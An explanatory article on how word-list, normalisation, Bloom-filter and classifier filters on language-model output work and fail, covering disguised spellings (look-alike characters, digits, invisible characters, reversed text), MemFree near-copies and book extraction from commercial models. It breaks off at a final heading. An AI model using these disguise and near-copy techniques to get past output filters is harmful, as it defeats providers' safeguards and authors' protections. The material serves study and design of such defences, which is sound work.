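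In 2004, Hotmail's filter blocked Craig Cockburn from using his surname, and Hotmail at first suggested that he get past it by spelling his name "C0ckburn", with a zero. Innocent names still trigger filters. In October 2026, the game publisher Chaosium renamed Shub-Niggurath, a god in its Cthulhu games, largely because automatic filters kept detecting a slur inside the name.

Filters that replace words can do damage that is harder to notice. In 2001 Yahoo's email service began replacing "eval", a JavaScript command, with "review", which turned "medieval" into "medireview". A filter that replaces "heck" with "gosh" would turn "check the timetable" into "cgosh the timetable".

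Whole-word matching prevents these errors, but it doesn't help when innocent text contains the listed word itself, as "Heck reaction" does. In 2024 Facebook blocked searches for pages containing "CP", an abbreviation for child pornography. CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, lost its page for a year.

### What a word list removed from C4

The largest study of such errors, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), examined training data rather than model outputs. It looked at what a word list had removed from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages for training language models. C4's makers had deleted every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

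The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The remaining 69% may still include harmful pages, because the list also targeted hateful language and the researchers did not judge each page. They also read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

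The researchers also estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets:

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The program classified pages by their wording and had no information about who wrote them, so these figures describe ways of writing. Dodge and colleagues point out that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it. Some Black speakers, for example, use a reclaimed slur among themselves without causing offence, but a word filter blocks every use.

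The list removed 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, and the others about 430. A longer text has more chances to contain a listed word, so a word list applied to a chatbot will probably block long answers more often than short ones.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) used web sentences that mention people's gender or origin to test the same list, another word list and two classifiers for cleaning training data. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because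 the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

A word list can also catch nearly all risky documents while flagging many harmless ones. The 6,178 biology terms in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the risky documents in each of two tests, but only 58% of the documents they flagged in one test and 44% in the other were risky.

### Over-blocking in model outputs

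Recent measurements on model outputs come from learned classifiers. *PGuard* (2026) presents several versions of a classifier that checks text as the model writes it. On harmless real-world text, these versions blocked between 2.3% and 2.8% of responses on average. At that rate, if a chatbot gave a million harmless answers a day, the classifier would block at least 23,000 of them.

How often a filter flags harmless text depends heavily on the kind of text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small classifier for Russian and English that flagged 4.3% of the harmless replies in a Russian test set and 19.3% in an English one. In a third set, which contained replies to people trying to get around a model's rules, it flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies, or 56%. Many of these were refusals.

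These figures don't predict a word list's error rate, which depends on the list's entries and on what users ask about. A list containing "heck" would rarely block innocent text in a cookery app but would often do so in a chemistry app, where users may ask about the Heck reaction.

### Repairing a disguised word step by step

Normalisation converts different written forms of a text to one standard form before the filter searches it. Suppose that someone writes "heck" with a full-width "Ｈ" (a wide form used in East Asian typesetting), a "3", a zero-width space, a Cyrillic "с" and three "k"s:

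| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Stored string | Ｈ3[zero-width space]сkkk |
| Remove invisible characters | Ｈ3сkkk |
| Apply NFKC and convert to lower case | h3сkkk, with a Cyrillic "с" |
| Replace look-alikes | h3ckkk, with a Latin "c" |
| Replace digits | heckkk |
| Collapse repeated letters | heck |

An exact search now finds the word. The program should make these changes to a copy and show the user the original if the search finds nothing. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes software that takes this approach when cleaning up scanned books. The software applies its strongest normalisation only to compare passages and never shows readers the result.

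Removing invisible characters lets a filter match "heck" written with a zero-width space inside. It can also make words with different meanings identical, even if the filter changes only a copy of the text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. If the filter's list contained one of these words, the filter would match both.

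Deleting a control character can leave the disguise in place. For example, a right-to-left override makes the stored string "kceh" display as "heck". If the program only deletes the override, the remaining "kceh" still does not match "heck", so it has to put the letters into display order first.

**NFKC.** Unicode can store some characters in more than one way. "Å", for instance, can be a single code point or an "A" followed by a combining ring. Unicode defines four normalisation forms that make such encodings consistent. NFKC, which filters often use, also replaces full-width letters and stylistic variants with plain characters. *Stringalign* (2026) gives the example of an ornate "𝔗" that becomes "T".

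These replacements lose information. For example, "10⁵" becomes "105". *Data interference* calls NFKC "destructive" for this reason but still recommends it for finding equivalent strings in collections of text.

NFKC does not merge Latin and Cyrillic letters, because they are different characters rather than variants of one. It also leaves the accent in "héck". *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, therefore splits each accented letter into a letter and a mark, then deletes the mark. In Spanish, this would turn "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"), so a filter that lists "ano" would also block "año".

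**Look-alike tables.** The Unicode Consortium publishes a table that assigns each look-alike character a standard representative, called its prototype. The Cyrillic "с", for example, has the Latin "c" as its prototype. To compare two strings, a program computes a "skeleton" for each:

1. Put the characters into display order.
2. Split accented letters into letters and marks.
3. Remove characters that are normally invisible.
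4. Replace each character with its prototype.
5. Split accented letters again, in case a replacement introduced any.

Two strings count as look-alikes if their skeletons are identical. A filter can compute the skeleton of every blocklist entry in advance and search the text's skeleton for them.

The Consortium designed the table for identifiers such as domain names, where wrongly rejecting a name does little harm, and it warns that the test can be "overly inclusive". The table replaces "m" with "rn", for example, because the two look alike in many fonts. A filter that lists "darn" would therefore block an answer about a dam. The table also maps many Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, so the Russian word "сор" ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English word "cop".

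A smaller table reduces such errors but misses more disguises. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compared the full Unicode table with a selection of 47 pairs. The full table repaired 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the selection repaired 61.8%. But when applied to unaltered human writing, the full table caused four of nine AI-text detectors to wrongly flag more of it as AI-generated, while the selection had no such effect. These detectors are learned, so the result shows that the larger table can increase false positives, but it doesn't show how many innocent texts a word list would block.

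The order of steps matters too. The look-alike table replaces capital "I" with "l", so it turns "heII", written with two capital "I"s, into "hell". If the program converts the text to lower case first, it gets "heii" and misses the word. But if it applies the table first, "IDIOT" becomes "lDlOT", which no longer matches "idiot". To catch both words, the filter has to search both versions.

**Digits and symbols.** The look-alike table does not turn "h3ck" into "heck", so the filter needs a separate table for leet speak. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxic chat in games, replaces 1 with "i", 3 with "e", 4 with "a", 5 with "s" and 7 with "t", among others. Some digits can stand for more than one letter, so whoever builds such a table has to choose. Replacing 1 with "i" turns "he11" into "heii", while the Unicode table treats 1 as "l" and gives "hell".

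Ordinary numbers can also turn into words. If a filter deletes punctuation and then applies the gaming table, "the 4:55 train" becomes "the ass train". A simple remedy is to convert digits only in strings that also contain letters.

A filter can turn "heeeeck" back into "heck" by reducing every run of a repeated letter to a single letter. This also changes words that are normally spelled with double letters, so the filter must shorten its blocked words in the same way. "Ass" then becomes "as", and the filter blocks one of the most common words in English. If the filter instead reduces runs of three or more letters to two, it no longer blocks "as", but "heeeeck" becomes "heeck" and gets through.

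Deleting all spaces repairs "h e c k", but it also joins neighbouring words. "An interview with Eckhart Tolle" then contains "heck", from the last letter of "with" and the first three of "Eckhart". Joining only runs of single letters avoids this error but misses "he ck".

These steps make it harder to filter text that appears while the model is writing. If the filter ignores repeats and invisible characters, hundreds of them could follow "he" before the "c" arrives, so the length of the longest entry no longer limits how much text the filter may have to hold back.

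### Edit distance

Normalisation undoes only the changes its designers expected. Approximate matching instead compares each word in the text with each blocklist entry and accepts small differences of any kind. The difference is usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another.

Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of another. Turning a word into an empty string takes one deletion per letter, and the reverse takes one insertion per letter:

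D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

For all other cells:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

The three options delete a letter, insert a letter, or pair the last letters of the two beginnings. The cost c of pairing them is 0 if they are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other. A program fills in the table row by row and reads the answer from the bottom right corner. For "heck" and "hekc":

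| | (empty) | h | e | k | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| h | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the last cell, the letters "k" and "c" differ and all three neighbouring cells contain 1, so adding one edit to any of them gives 2. The swap therefore takes two edits, for example deleting the "c" and reinserting it after the "k".

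People often swap adjacent letters, so many programs count a swap as a single edit. They add a fourth option, D(i − 2, j − 2) + 1, which applies when the two beginnings end in the same two letters in opposite orders. In this table, D(2, 2) is 0, so the distance between "heck" and "hekc" falls to 1.

With swaps counted this way, a threshold of one catches all 233 single-change variants of "heck". But these include the ordinary words "neck", "deck" and "hack", each one replacement away, and "check", one insertion away. Whole-word matching had stopped the filter from blocking "check", but approximate matching blocks it again. A threshold of two would also block "he", "her", "here", "help" and "week".

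Fewer words are spelled like a long word than like a short one, so a provider can allow more edits when matching long words and require an exact match for words of four letters or fewer. The filter then won't mistake "neck" for "heck", but it will also miss "hecc". Because many swear words are short, it will miss many misspelled ones.

Approximate matching is also slower. Checking a 350-word answer against a list of 10,000 entries takes up to 3.5 million comparisons, each with its own table. The program can skip pairs whose lengths differ by more than the threshold, because every extra letter requires at least one edit.

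The benefit can be small, as the five-point gain in recall in Sood and colleagues' test suggests.

### When forbidden text is rare

Loosening a filter does the most harm when forbidden text is rare, because even a low error rate then applies to a very large number of innocent outputs. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains forbidden text, and that a provider checks a million outputs. With exact matching, the filter catches 80% of the forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the innocent ones. With a threshold of one edit, it catches 95% but wrongly blocks 2%, because answers often contain words like "check". The rates are invented:

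| | Exact matching | One edit allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outputs blocked (of 1,000) | 800 | 950 |
| Innocent outputs blocked (of 999,000) | 999 | 19,980 |
| Innocent share of all blocked outputs | 56% | 95% |

The looser filter stops 150 more forbidden outputs but blocks 18,981 more innocent ones, or about 127 for each additional forbidden output it stops. At least half of the outputs it blocks would be forbidden only if it blocked no more than about 0.1% of innocent outputs, a twentieth of the assumed rate.

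Learned classifiers also flag innocent text, and when most messages are harmless, these false alarms can outnumber the correct flags. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, cite a comparison of three classifiers on real messages from Polish users, about 97% of which were harmless. The share of flagged messages that were harmful was 77.7% for the best classifier, 31.6% for the second and 11.4% for the third. The third belongs to the Qwen3Guard family, which did very well on a test set that contained only harmful prompts and so could not measure over-blocking. Górski and colleagues conclude that providers have to test a filter on the mix of text it will receive.

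### Tests of repair systems

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes an early repair system that corrects misspelled words before the text reaches a classifier. The system identifies each word from its first letter, its last letter, the letters between them in any order, and the rest of the sentence. Swapping letters inside a word therefore doesn't change how the system represents it.

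The classifier, based on the 2018 language model BERT, had to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. An attacker tried every allowed change inside the longer words until one made the classifier fail. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Defence | No changes | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Further training on misspelled reviews that fooled the classifier | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
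| After the Deadline, an ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recogniser, second model for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words replaced with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version with a second model had the lowest error rate, misrecognising 6.9% of words, compared with 10.6% for the version that used "a". But the version that used "a" protected the classifier slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain that it turns many different misspellings into the same output, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to influence the classifier.

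A word-list filter would not have that advantage. If the recogniser cannot identify "h3ck" and replaces it with "a", the list has nothing left to match. A classifier can still use the rest of the sentence, but a word-list filter needs the recogniser to recover the exact word, so the recogniser's vocabulary must include every forbidden word.

Correction can also damage innocent text. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the version that used "a" lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it changed some correctly spelled names.

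Górski and colleagues tested a more recent system that works by normalisation. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, joins spaced-out letters, collapses repeats and turns digits back into letters, but leaves numbers and web and email addresses alone. They altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways and counted how often their classifier's decisions differed from those on the original prompts:

| Alteration | Decisions changed without repair | Decisions changed with repair |
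|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

By design, the system does not restore missing accents, because a program cannot reliably place them. It did worst when several alterations occurred together, and people who disguise words can easily combine them.

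Górski and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote both the alterations and the repairs, so an attacker with other tricks would probably do better. Almost all the prompts were harmful, so the test shows that the repairs recover disguised text, but not how many innocent messages they would cause the filter to block.

Oblakov and colleagues trained their classifier on altered examples, both harmful and harmless, instead of normalising the text. It wrongly flagged 5.3% of 450 harmless Russian requests in their original form and 13.9% across eight kinds of alteration. The rate was 26.2% for text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a common accident for people who switch between Russian and English. Over six rounds of changes to the training data, the rates of catching disguised harmful text and blocking altered harmless text repeatedly rose or fell together.

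### Exceptions and context rules

The standard remedy for the Scunthorpe problem is an exception list. The filter ignores a match if it lies entirely inside an approved word. If "heck" is blocked and "check" is approved, "check" passes but "check what the heck happened" does not. In 2008, the filter on a free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because it compared words by sound, and "wh" in Māori usually sounds like "f". The town solved the problem by adding its name to the exceptions.

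The filter should look for exceptions in the original text, before normalisation. If it first deletes spaces, "c heck" becomes "check" and passes as an approved word.

A filter with approximate matching can use a whole dictionary as its exception list. It then blocks a near match only if the string is not a real word, so it allows "neck" and "hack" but blocks "hecc" and "hekc". In the example with a million outputs, suppose this reduces the share of innocent outputs blocked from 2% to 0.3%. Suppose it also reduces the number of forbidden outputs caught from 950 to 940, because a few disguises are real words. The filter then blocks 2,997 innocent outputs, which make up 76% of all blocked outputs, down from 95%.

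Most of the remaining errors would involve words missing from the dictionary, such as surnames, place names, dialect spellings and foreign words. The surnames "Beck" and "Keck", for example, are each one letter away from "heck". As with C4, the errors would mainly affect people whose names or ways of writing the filter's makers had not considered.

A context rule allows a blocked word in specific phrases where it is innocent. The regular expression `\bheck\b(?! reaction)` matches "heck" unless "reaction" follows, and a provider could add similar rules for "coupling" and for the name "Richard Heck". Each rule is easy to test, but someone has to think of it, usually after a user has complained. Each rule also lets through some text that the filter should block, such as "what the heck reaction was that".

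### Languages without spaces between words

A program processing Chinese text has to guess the word boundaries, and a disguised word is likely to mislead it because the word is not in its dictionary. Searching for substrings instead causes many Scunthorpe errors. In July 2011, rumours spread that the former Chinese leader Jiang Zemin had died, and censors blocked web searches for the surname Jiang. The same character means "river", so searches about the Yangtze failed too.

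Thai and Khmer also lack visible spaces between words, although writers can mark the breaks with zero-width spaces. A filter that deletes all invisible characters removes these breaks. *Institutional Books* still removes zero-width spaces, because the software that reads scanned pages inserts them inconsistently.

German writes compounds as single words, so a filter must search inside words to find a listed term in a compound. That search also finds "sex" in "Staatsexamen", a state examination.

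Chinese writers also use disguises that the repairs for alphabetic text do not cover. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of romance video game fans, found that nearly 40% of the toxic expressions in its sample from the social network Weibo were written in an altered form. Some writers replace a character with another that sounds the same, and others use initials, such as "sb" for "shabi" ("idiot").

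The study proposes, but did not test, converting posts to pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, and comparing them with known insults by sound. Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, ignoring tone, so many unrelated words share a pinyin spelling, and a filter that compares words by sound would need a long list of exceptions. Initials are even more ambiguous, since "sb" is also a common English abbreviation for "somebody".

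## Filters that block exact copies of training text

Providers also filter by form to stop a model from reproducing passages of its training text. A model can memorise passages that may include a person's phone number, pages of a novel or another programmer's code. Exact matching seems better suited to this job than to blocking profanity because the forbidden thing is itself a string, which the provider has and can compare with the output character by character.

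A filter that looks for long matches should also seldom block text that wasn't copied, because two writers rarely produce the same forty words independently. Short matches can be accidental, as when "heck" occurs inside "check".

A provider could instead delete the passages before training, but *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that a model trained without the matching text can sometimes still complete a passage word for word.

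### Looking up runs of text

A word list has thousands of entries, while a training collection may fill hundreds of gigabytes. To search for copies of any part of it, the program cuts the output into overlapping runs of n tokens, called n-grams, and looks up each run in a table made from the training text. If we treat words as tokens and set n to 4, "Oh heck we missed the train" contains three runs:

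- oh heck we missed
- heck we missed the
- we missed the train

Any copied stretch of at least n tokens contains at least one stored run. If the filter checks text as the model generates it, each new token completes only one n-token run, so the filter needs one lookup per token.

The table is usually a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. It is a row of m bits, all initially 0, with k hash functions that each turn a run into a position in the row. To store a run, the program sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To look up a run, it computes the positions again and checks the bits. In this invented example, k is 2 and the row starts with only zeros:

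| Action | Run | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | oh heck we missed | 2, 7 | both bits become 1 |
| Store | we missed the train | 4, 9 | both bits become 1 |
| Look up | we caught the bus | 4, 5 | bit 5 is 0, so no match |
| Look up | we caught the train | 2, 9 | both bits are 1, so a false alarm |

The filter never misses a stored run, because storing more runs never changes a 1 back to 0. But it can wrongly match a run that was never stored if other runs have set all the bits that run uses, as in the last row.

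*Extending the Applicability of Bloom Filters by Relaxing their Parameter Constraints* (2025) gives the standard formula for the false-alarm rate. After the program has stored N runs, the probability that a particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kN/m). A false alarm requires all k bits to be 1:

P(false alarm) ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With ten bits per stored run and seven hash functions, kN/m is 0.7. About half the bits are then 1, and the false-alarm rate is 0.503⁷, or 0.8%. More memory reduces the rate quickly:

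| Bits per run | Hash functions | Size for a billion runs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 GB | 9.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 1.25 GB | 0.8% |
| 20 | 14 | 2.5 GB | 0.007% |

A Bloom filter stores only bits, so its size does not depend on how long the runs of text are. *StarCoder* (2023), which presents an open model for writing code, describes a Bloom filter for 50-character strings from the model's training data. The filter takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the data's size.

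Even if each lookup has only a 1% chance of a false alarm, an answer that needs 50 lookups has about a 40% chance of at least one. This matters little if the filter only makes the model choose another word, but a filter that withheld the whole answer would need a much lower rate.

*Data Portraits* (2023) points out that a company could also publish a Bloom filter of its training data without revealing the text. The hashes in Copilot's word list were easy to reverse, but reversing the filter this way would require trying every possible 50-character string, which nobody can do.

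### A filter that stopped exact copies

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter of this kind, called MemFree, to find out what would still get through. MemFree bans stored sequences of ten tokens. When a token would complete one, the model uses the next most likely token instead.

The researchers tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 GB. Storing every ten-token run in the Pile would have taken 40.5 GB. Because models are most likely to memorise repeated text, the researchers stored only runs that occurred at least ten times, which reduced the filter to 1.6 GB. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

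They then gave the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the Pile and had it write the next 50. It reproduced more than 12,000 of the original continuations exactly without the filter, and four with it. Those four occurred too rarely in the Pile for the filter to include them.

But many of the new continuations were still recognisable copies. When the filter blocked the usual token, the model often produced a variant of it and then returned to the memorised text. It wrote "Wildife" for "Wildlife" in the name of a California government department, "French quarter" for "French Quarter", and "claims" for "claim". In other cases it changed the spacing or used a synonym.

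One change can stop several runs from matching. If the model writes "Oh heck we mised the train", none of the three runs in the earlier example matches, because all three contain "missed". With runs of ten tokens, the model can copy nine tokens after each changed one without triggering the filter, so five changes are enough to get a 50-token passage through with 90% of it intact.

This weakness comes partly from how MemFree responds to a match. A passage of 50 tokens with up to four substitutions must still contain ten unchanged tokens in a row, so a filter that withheld every answer containing a match would catch it. MemFree instead replaces tokens until no match remains, so it can produce a near-copy that passes.

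Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They treated a passage scoring above 0.75 as a copy. By this measure, models without a filter copied up to twice as many passages as an exact comparison would find. With MemFree, the average score stayed around 0.6 for models of all sizes, lower than without the filter but still high.

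The score is a rough guide to harm. In a sample of filtered outputs with scores above 0.9, most were repetitive text or lists of numbers. One counted upwards from 293, which a model can do without having memorised anything. The researchers warn that people might not recognise every output above the threshold as a copy.

They also gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the openings of well-known texts in altered formatting. Given the openings of 42 open-source software licences, the newer of two GPT-3 versions continued 30 nearly word for word when the opening had its normal formatting, 25 when it was in lowercase and 13 when it was in capitals. The continuations followed the altered formatting. A filter could undo such changes by ignoring capitals and spacing, but that wouldn't help with a misspelling such as "Wildife" or with a synonym.

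MemFree also interfered with ordinary text. The researchers searched for stored runs in the reference answers of several standard language tests. Among summaries of US bills, 88.6% contained at least one match, such as part of the name "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". Some of these matches came from the filter's false-alarm rate of about 1%. In one Russian test, 42.9% of all runs matched. GPT-Neo's tokenizer was designed for English and splits foreign words into many pieces, so ten tokens of Russian may be only a few common words.

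### How long a match should be

A filter that blocks shorter runs of matching text catches more near-copies but also blocks more ordinary phrases. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model produces matching text without having memorised it. They gave OLMo 2, an open model, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it wrote the next ten tokens exactly. It did so about 24% as often for passages it had never seen as for passages in its training data, so many short matches occur because the English is predictable.

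Researchers usually require at least 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words, before they treat a match as evidence of memorisation (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). A filter with that threshold would rarely block text that was not memorised, but changing one word in the middle of a 50-token passage would defeat it.

A passage has too many near-copies for a filter to list. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that a 50-token passage has more than 10¹² variants with at most two substituted tokens, for a vocabulary of 32,000. Most are nonsense that a model would never write, but a model can write the plausible ones. The largest OLMo 2 model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing a passage exactly for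 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested. Including continuations within five token edits of the original raised the share to at least 2.57%.

The difference was larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's Llama 2. With the 70-billion-parameter version, 1,606 passages reached the threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact continuation had no chance of appearing under the test's settings. The near-copies typically differed from the original in spelling, punctuation or the spacing around a dash. The experiment used no filter, so models make such changes on their own. A filter that required all 50 tokens to match would miss these near-copies, but one that looked for ten-token runs would still catch many of them.

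### Rewriting the copied passage

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, combined a Bloom filter with a second language model. Their system, BloomScrub, ignores capitalization, spacing and punctuation, looks up runs of 25 characters in the filter, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation exceeds a set length, the second model rewrites the answer and the system checks it again. If several attempts fail, it can refuse to answer.

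To make copying likely, the researchers trained a small Llama model further on news articles and then gave it the beginning of each article. The table shows the longest stretch, in characters, that any answer shared with the rest of its article:

| Method | New York Times articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 | 314 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |
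| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 |

MemFree broke up the long quotations but hardly increased the edit distance between the answers and the originals, so most of the copied text remained. BloomScrub's rewriting changed much more of the text. With a limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of its answers about the New York Times articles still contained a quotation over the limit, and refusals reduced this to zero.

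Some of the remaining quotations were long names that a writer cannot reasonably paraphrase, such as a church's 62-character name. The guarantee covers only literal quotation, and Zhang and colleagues describe copying by paraphrase or imitation as an open problem.

### Books, lyrics and the law

Recent studies have found memorised text far longer than the passages in the 2022 experiment. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

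Commercial products have also reproduced books. In tests from August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained 76.8% of the Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 by asking directly (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Most of their attempts with other books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced both, but *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (November 2026) describes near-verbatim copying as a persistent problem in commercial systems.

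Changing a few words to avoid an exact match doesn't necessarily avoid copyright infringement, because US courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They also cite a Munich court's November 2025 ruling that ChatGPT infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

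*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a text may infringe copyright without shared wording if it takes over a story's structure or the relations between its characters, which a search for matching strings would not detect.

### Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub Copilot has a filter for copied code, in addition to the list of offensive words that outsiders recovered in 2021. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option, introduced that June, to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring whitespace.

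Ippolito and colleagues found that this filter missed memorised code when Copilot adapted it to the style of the surrounding program, for example by renaming variables. Copilot also produced near-copies without such prompting, with different capitalisation, small errors or changed whitespace. The whitespace cases were surprising because GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers suspected that Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces, and they write that a test with added tabs can confirm this.

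GitHub (2023) then announced a private test of a feature that shows developers where matching code appears and under which licence. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Depending on the user's choice, it then discards a match or shows it with links to the matching files and any licence it found. Some Copilot products cannot block matches and only provide references.

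Typically, under 1% of Copilot's suggestions match code in GitHub's index. GitHub updates the index every few months, so the newest code may be missing. The index also does not cover private repositories or other websites. For suggestions that appear while a developer types, Copilot gives references only if the developer accepts them unchanged.

Giving the developer a link to the matching source is often better than blocking the output, since most open-source licences allow copying on certain conditions, such as naming the author. A mistaken match also does less harm, because the developer can ignore the link. But if the search misses a near-copy, the developer gets no link and may take the code for new.

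### The copied string as a stand-in

Filters that block exact copies of training text have the same weakness as profanity filters. Both use a specific string as a proxy for the harm the policy is meant to prevent, so a small change to the text can get past the filter while the harm remains. A provider may ban "heck" to spare readers a swear word, but readers still recognize "h3ck" as one. Similarly, it may block a page of a novel to protect the author's rights, but a copy with five spelling mistakes can still replace the original for a reader.

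A long passage is even easier to disguise than a short word, because a page can contain dozens of errors and remain easy to recognise, while one wrong letter can turn "heck" into "neck". The model can also make these changes without a user's help, as GPT-Neo did when MemFree blocked its first choice of next token.

The filter can also block copying that is allowed, as when a model quotes a statute, a software licence or a novel whose copyright has expired. To avoid this, the provider has to leave such text out of the table, which requires someone to decide in advance what people may copy.

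Exact matching works better when a small change destroys the value of the string. A password with one wrong letter is useless to a thief who doesn't know which letter is wrong. Even then, the filter has to ignore spaces and punctuation, because a thief can easily remove any that the model adds.

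## Judging by meaning instead, and the limits of any output filter

A provider that wants to prevent swearing in any spelling can have a program judge what a text conveys. Today that program is usually a learned classifier, often a language model itself. Glukhov and colleagues mention OpenAI's moderation model, which learned to recognise 11 kinds of undesirable text. Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ball and colleagues note that such filters are still much smaller than the chatbots they check, because a larger filter would be slow and expensive.

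### How a classifier recognises a spelling it has never seen

A very simple classifier looks for features of the text, gives each one a weight and adds them up. It then turns the sum z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose that a classifier for swearing starts at −3. It adds 2 for the phrase "what the", 3 for a word that begins with "hec", 1 for a word that ends in "ck" and 2 for a digit inside a word, and it subtracts 4 for the word "reaction". These weights are invented:

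| Text | Sum | Probability of swearing |
|---|---|---|
| what the heck | −3 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 3 | 95% |
| what the h3ck | −3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 2 | 88% |
| what the hekc | −3 + 2 = −1 | 27% |
| the Heck reaction | −3 + 3 + 1 − 4 = −3 | 5% |
| check the timetable | −3 + 1 = −2 | 12% |

If the filter blocks everything above 50%, it catches "h3ck", although nobody put that spelling on a list. The misspelling removes one clue, but the others are enough. The filter also lets the chemistry answer through. But it misses "hekc", which has none of the features of "heck" that the classifier uses.

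Developers don't choose the weights by hand. They show the program labelled examples, and after each one it changes the weights of the features it found:

new weight = old weight + η(y − p)

Here y is 1 for swearing and 0 for harmless text, and η sets the size of the step. If the program learns from "what the hekc" with η = 1, the starting value and the weight of "what the" both rise by 0.73. The probability for "what the hekc" rises from 27% to 61%, so the filter now blocks it. But "what the timetable says" has the same features, so the filter blocks that too. Harmless examples with "what the" would lower the weights again, so the training data needs plenty of them.

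Large classifiers learn their own features and combine them in many layers. How a classifier divides text partly determines what it can learn about spelling. One that takes whole words as input may treat "h3ck" as an unknown word, while one that takes single characters still receives three of the four letters of "heck" in their usual places.

### Tests on misspelled text

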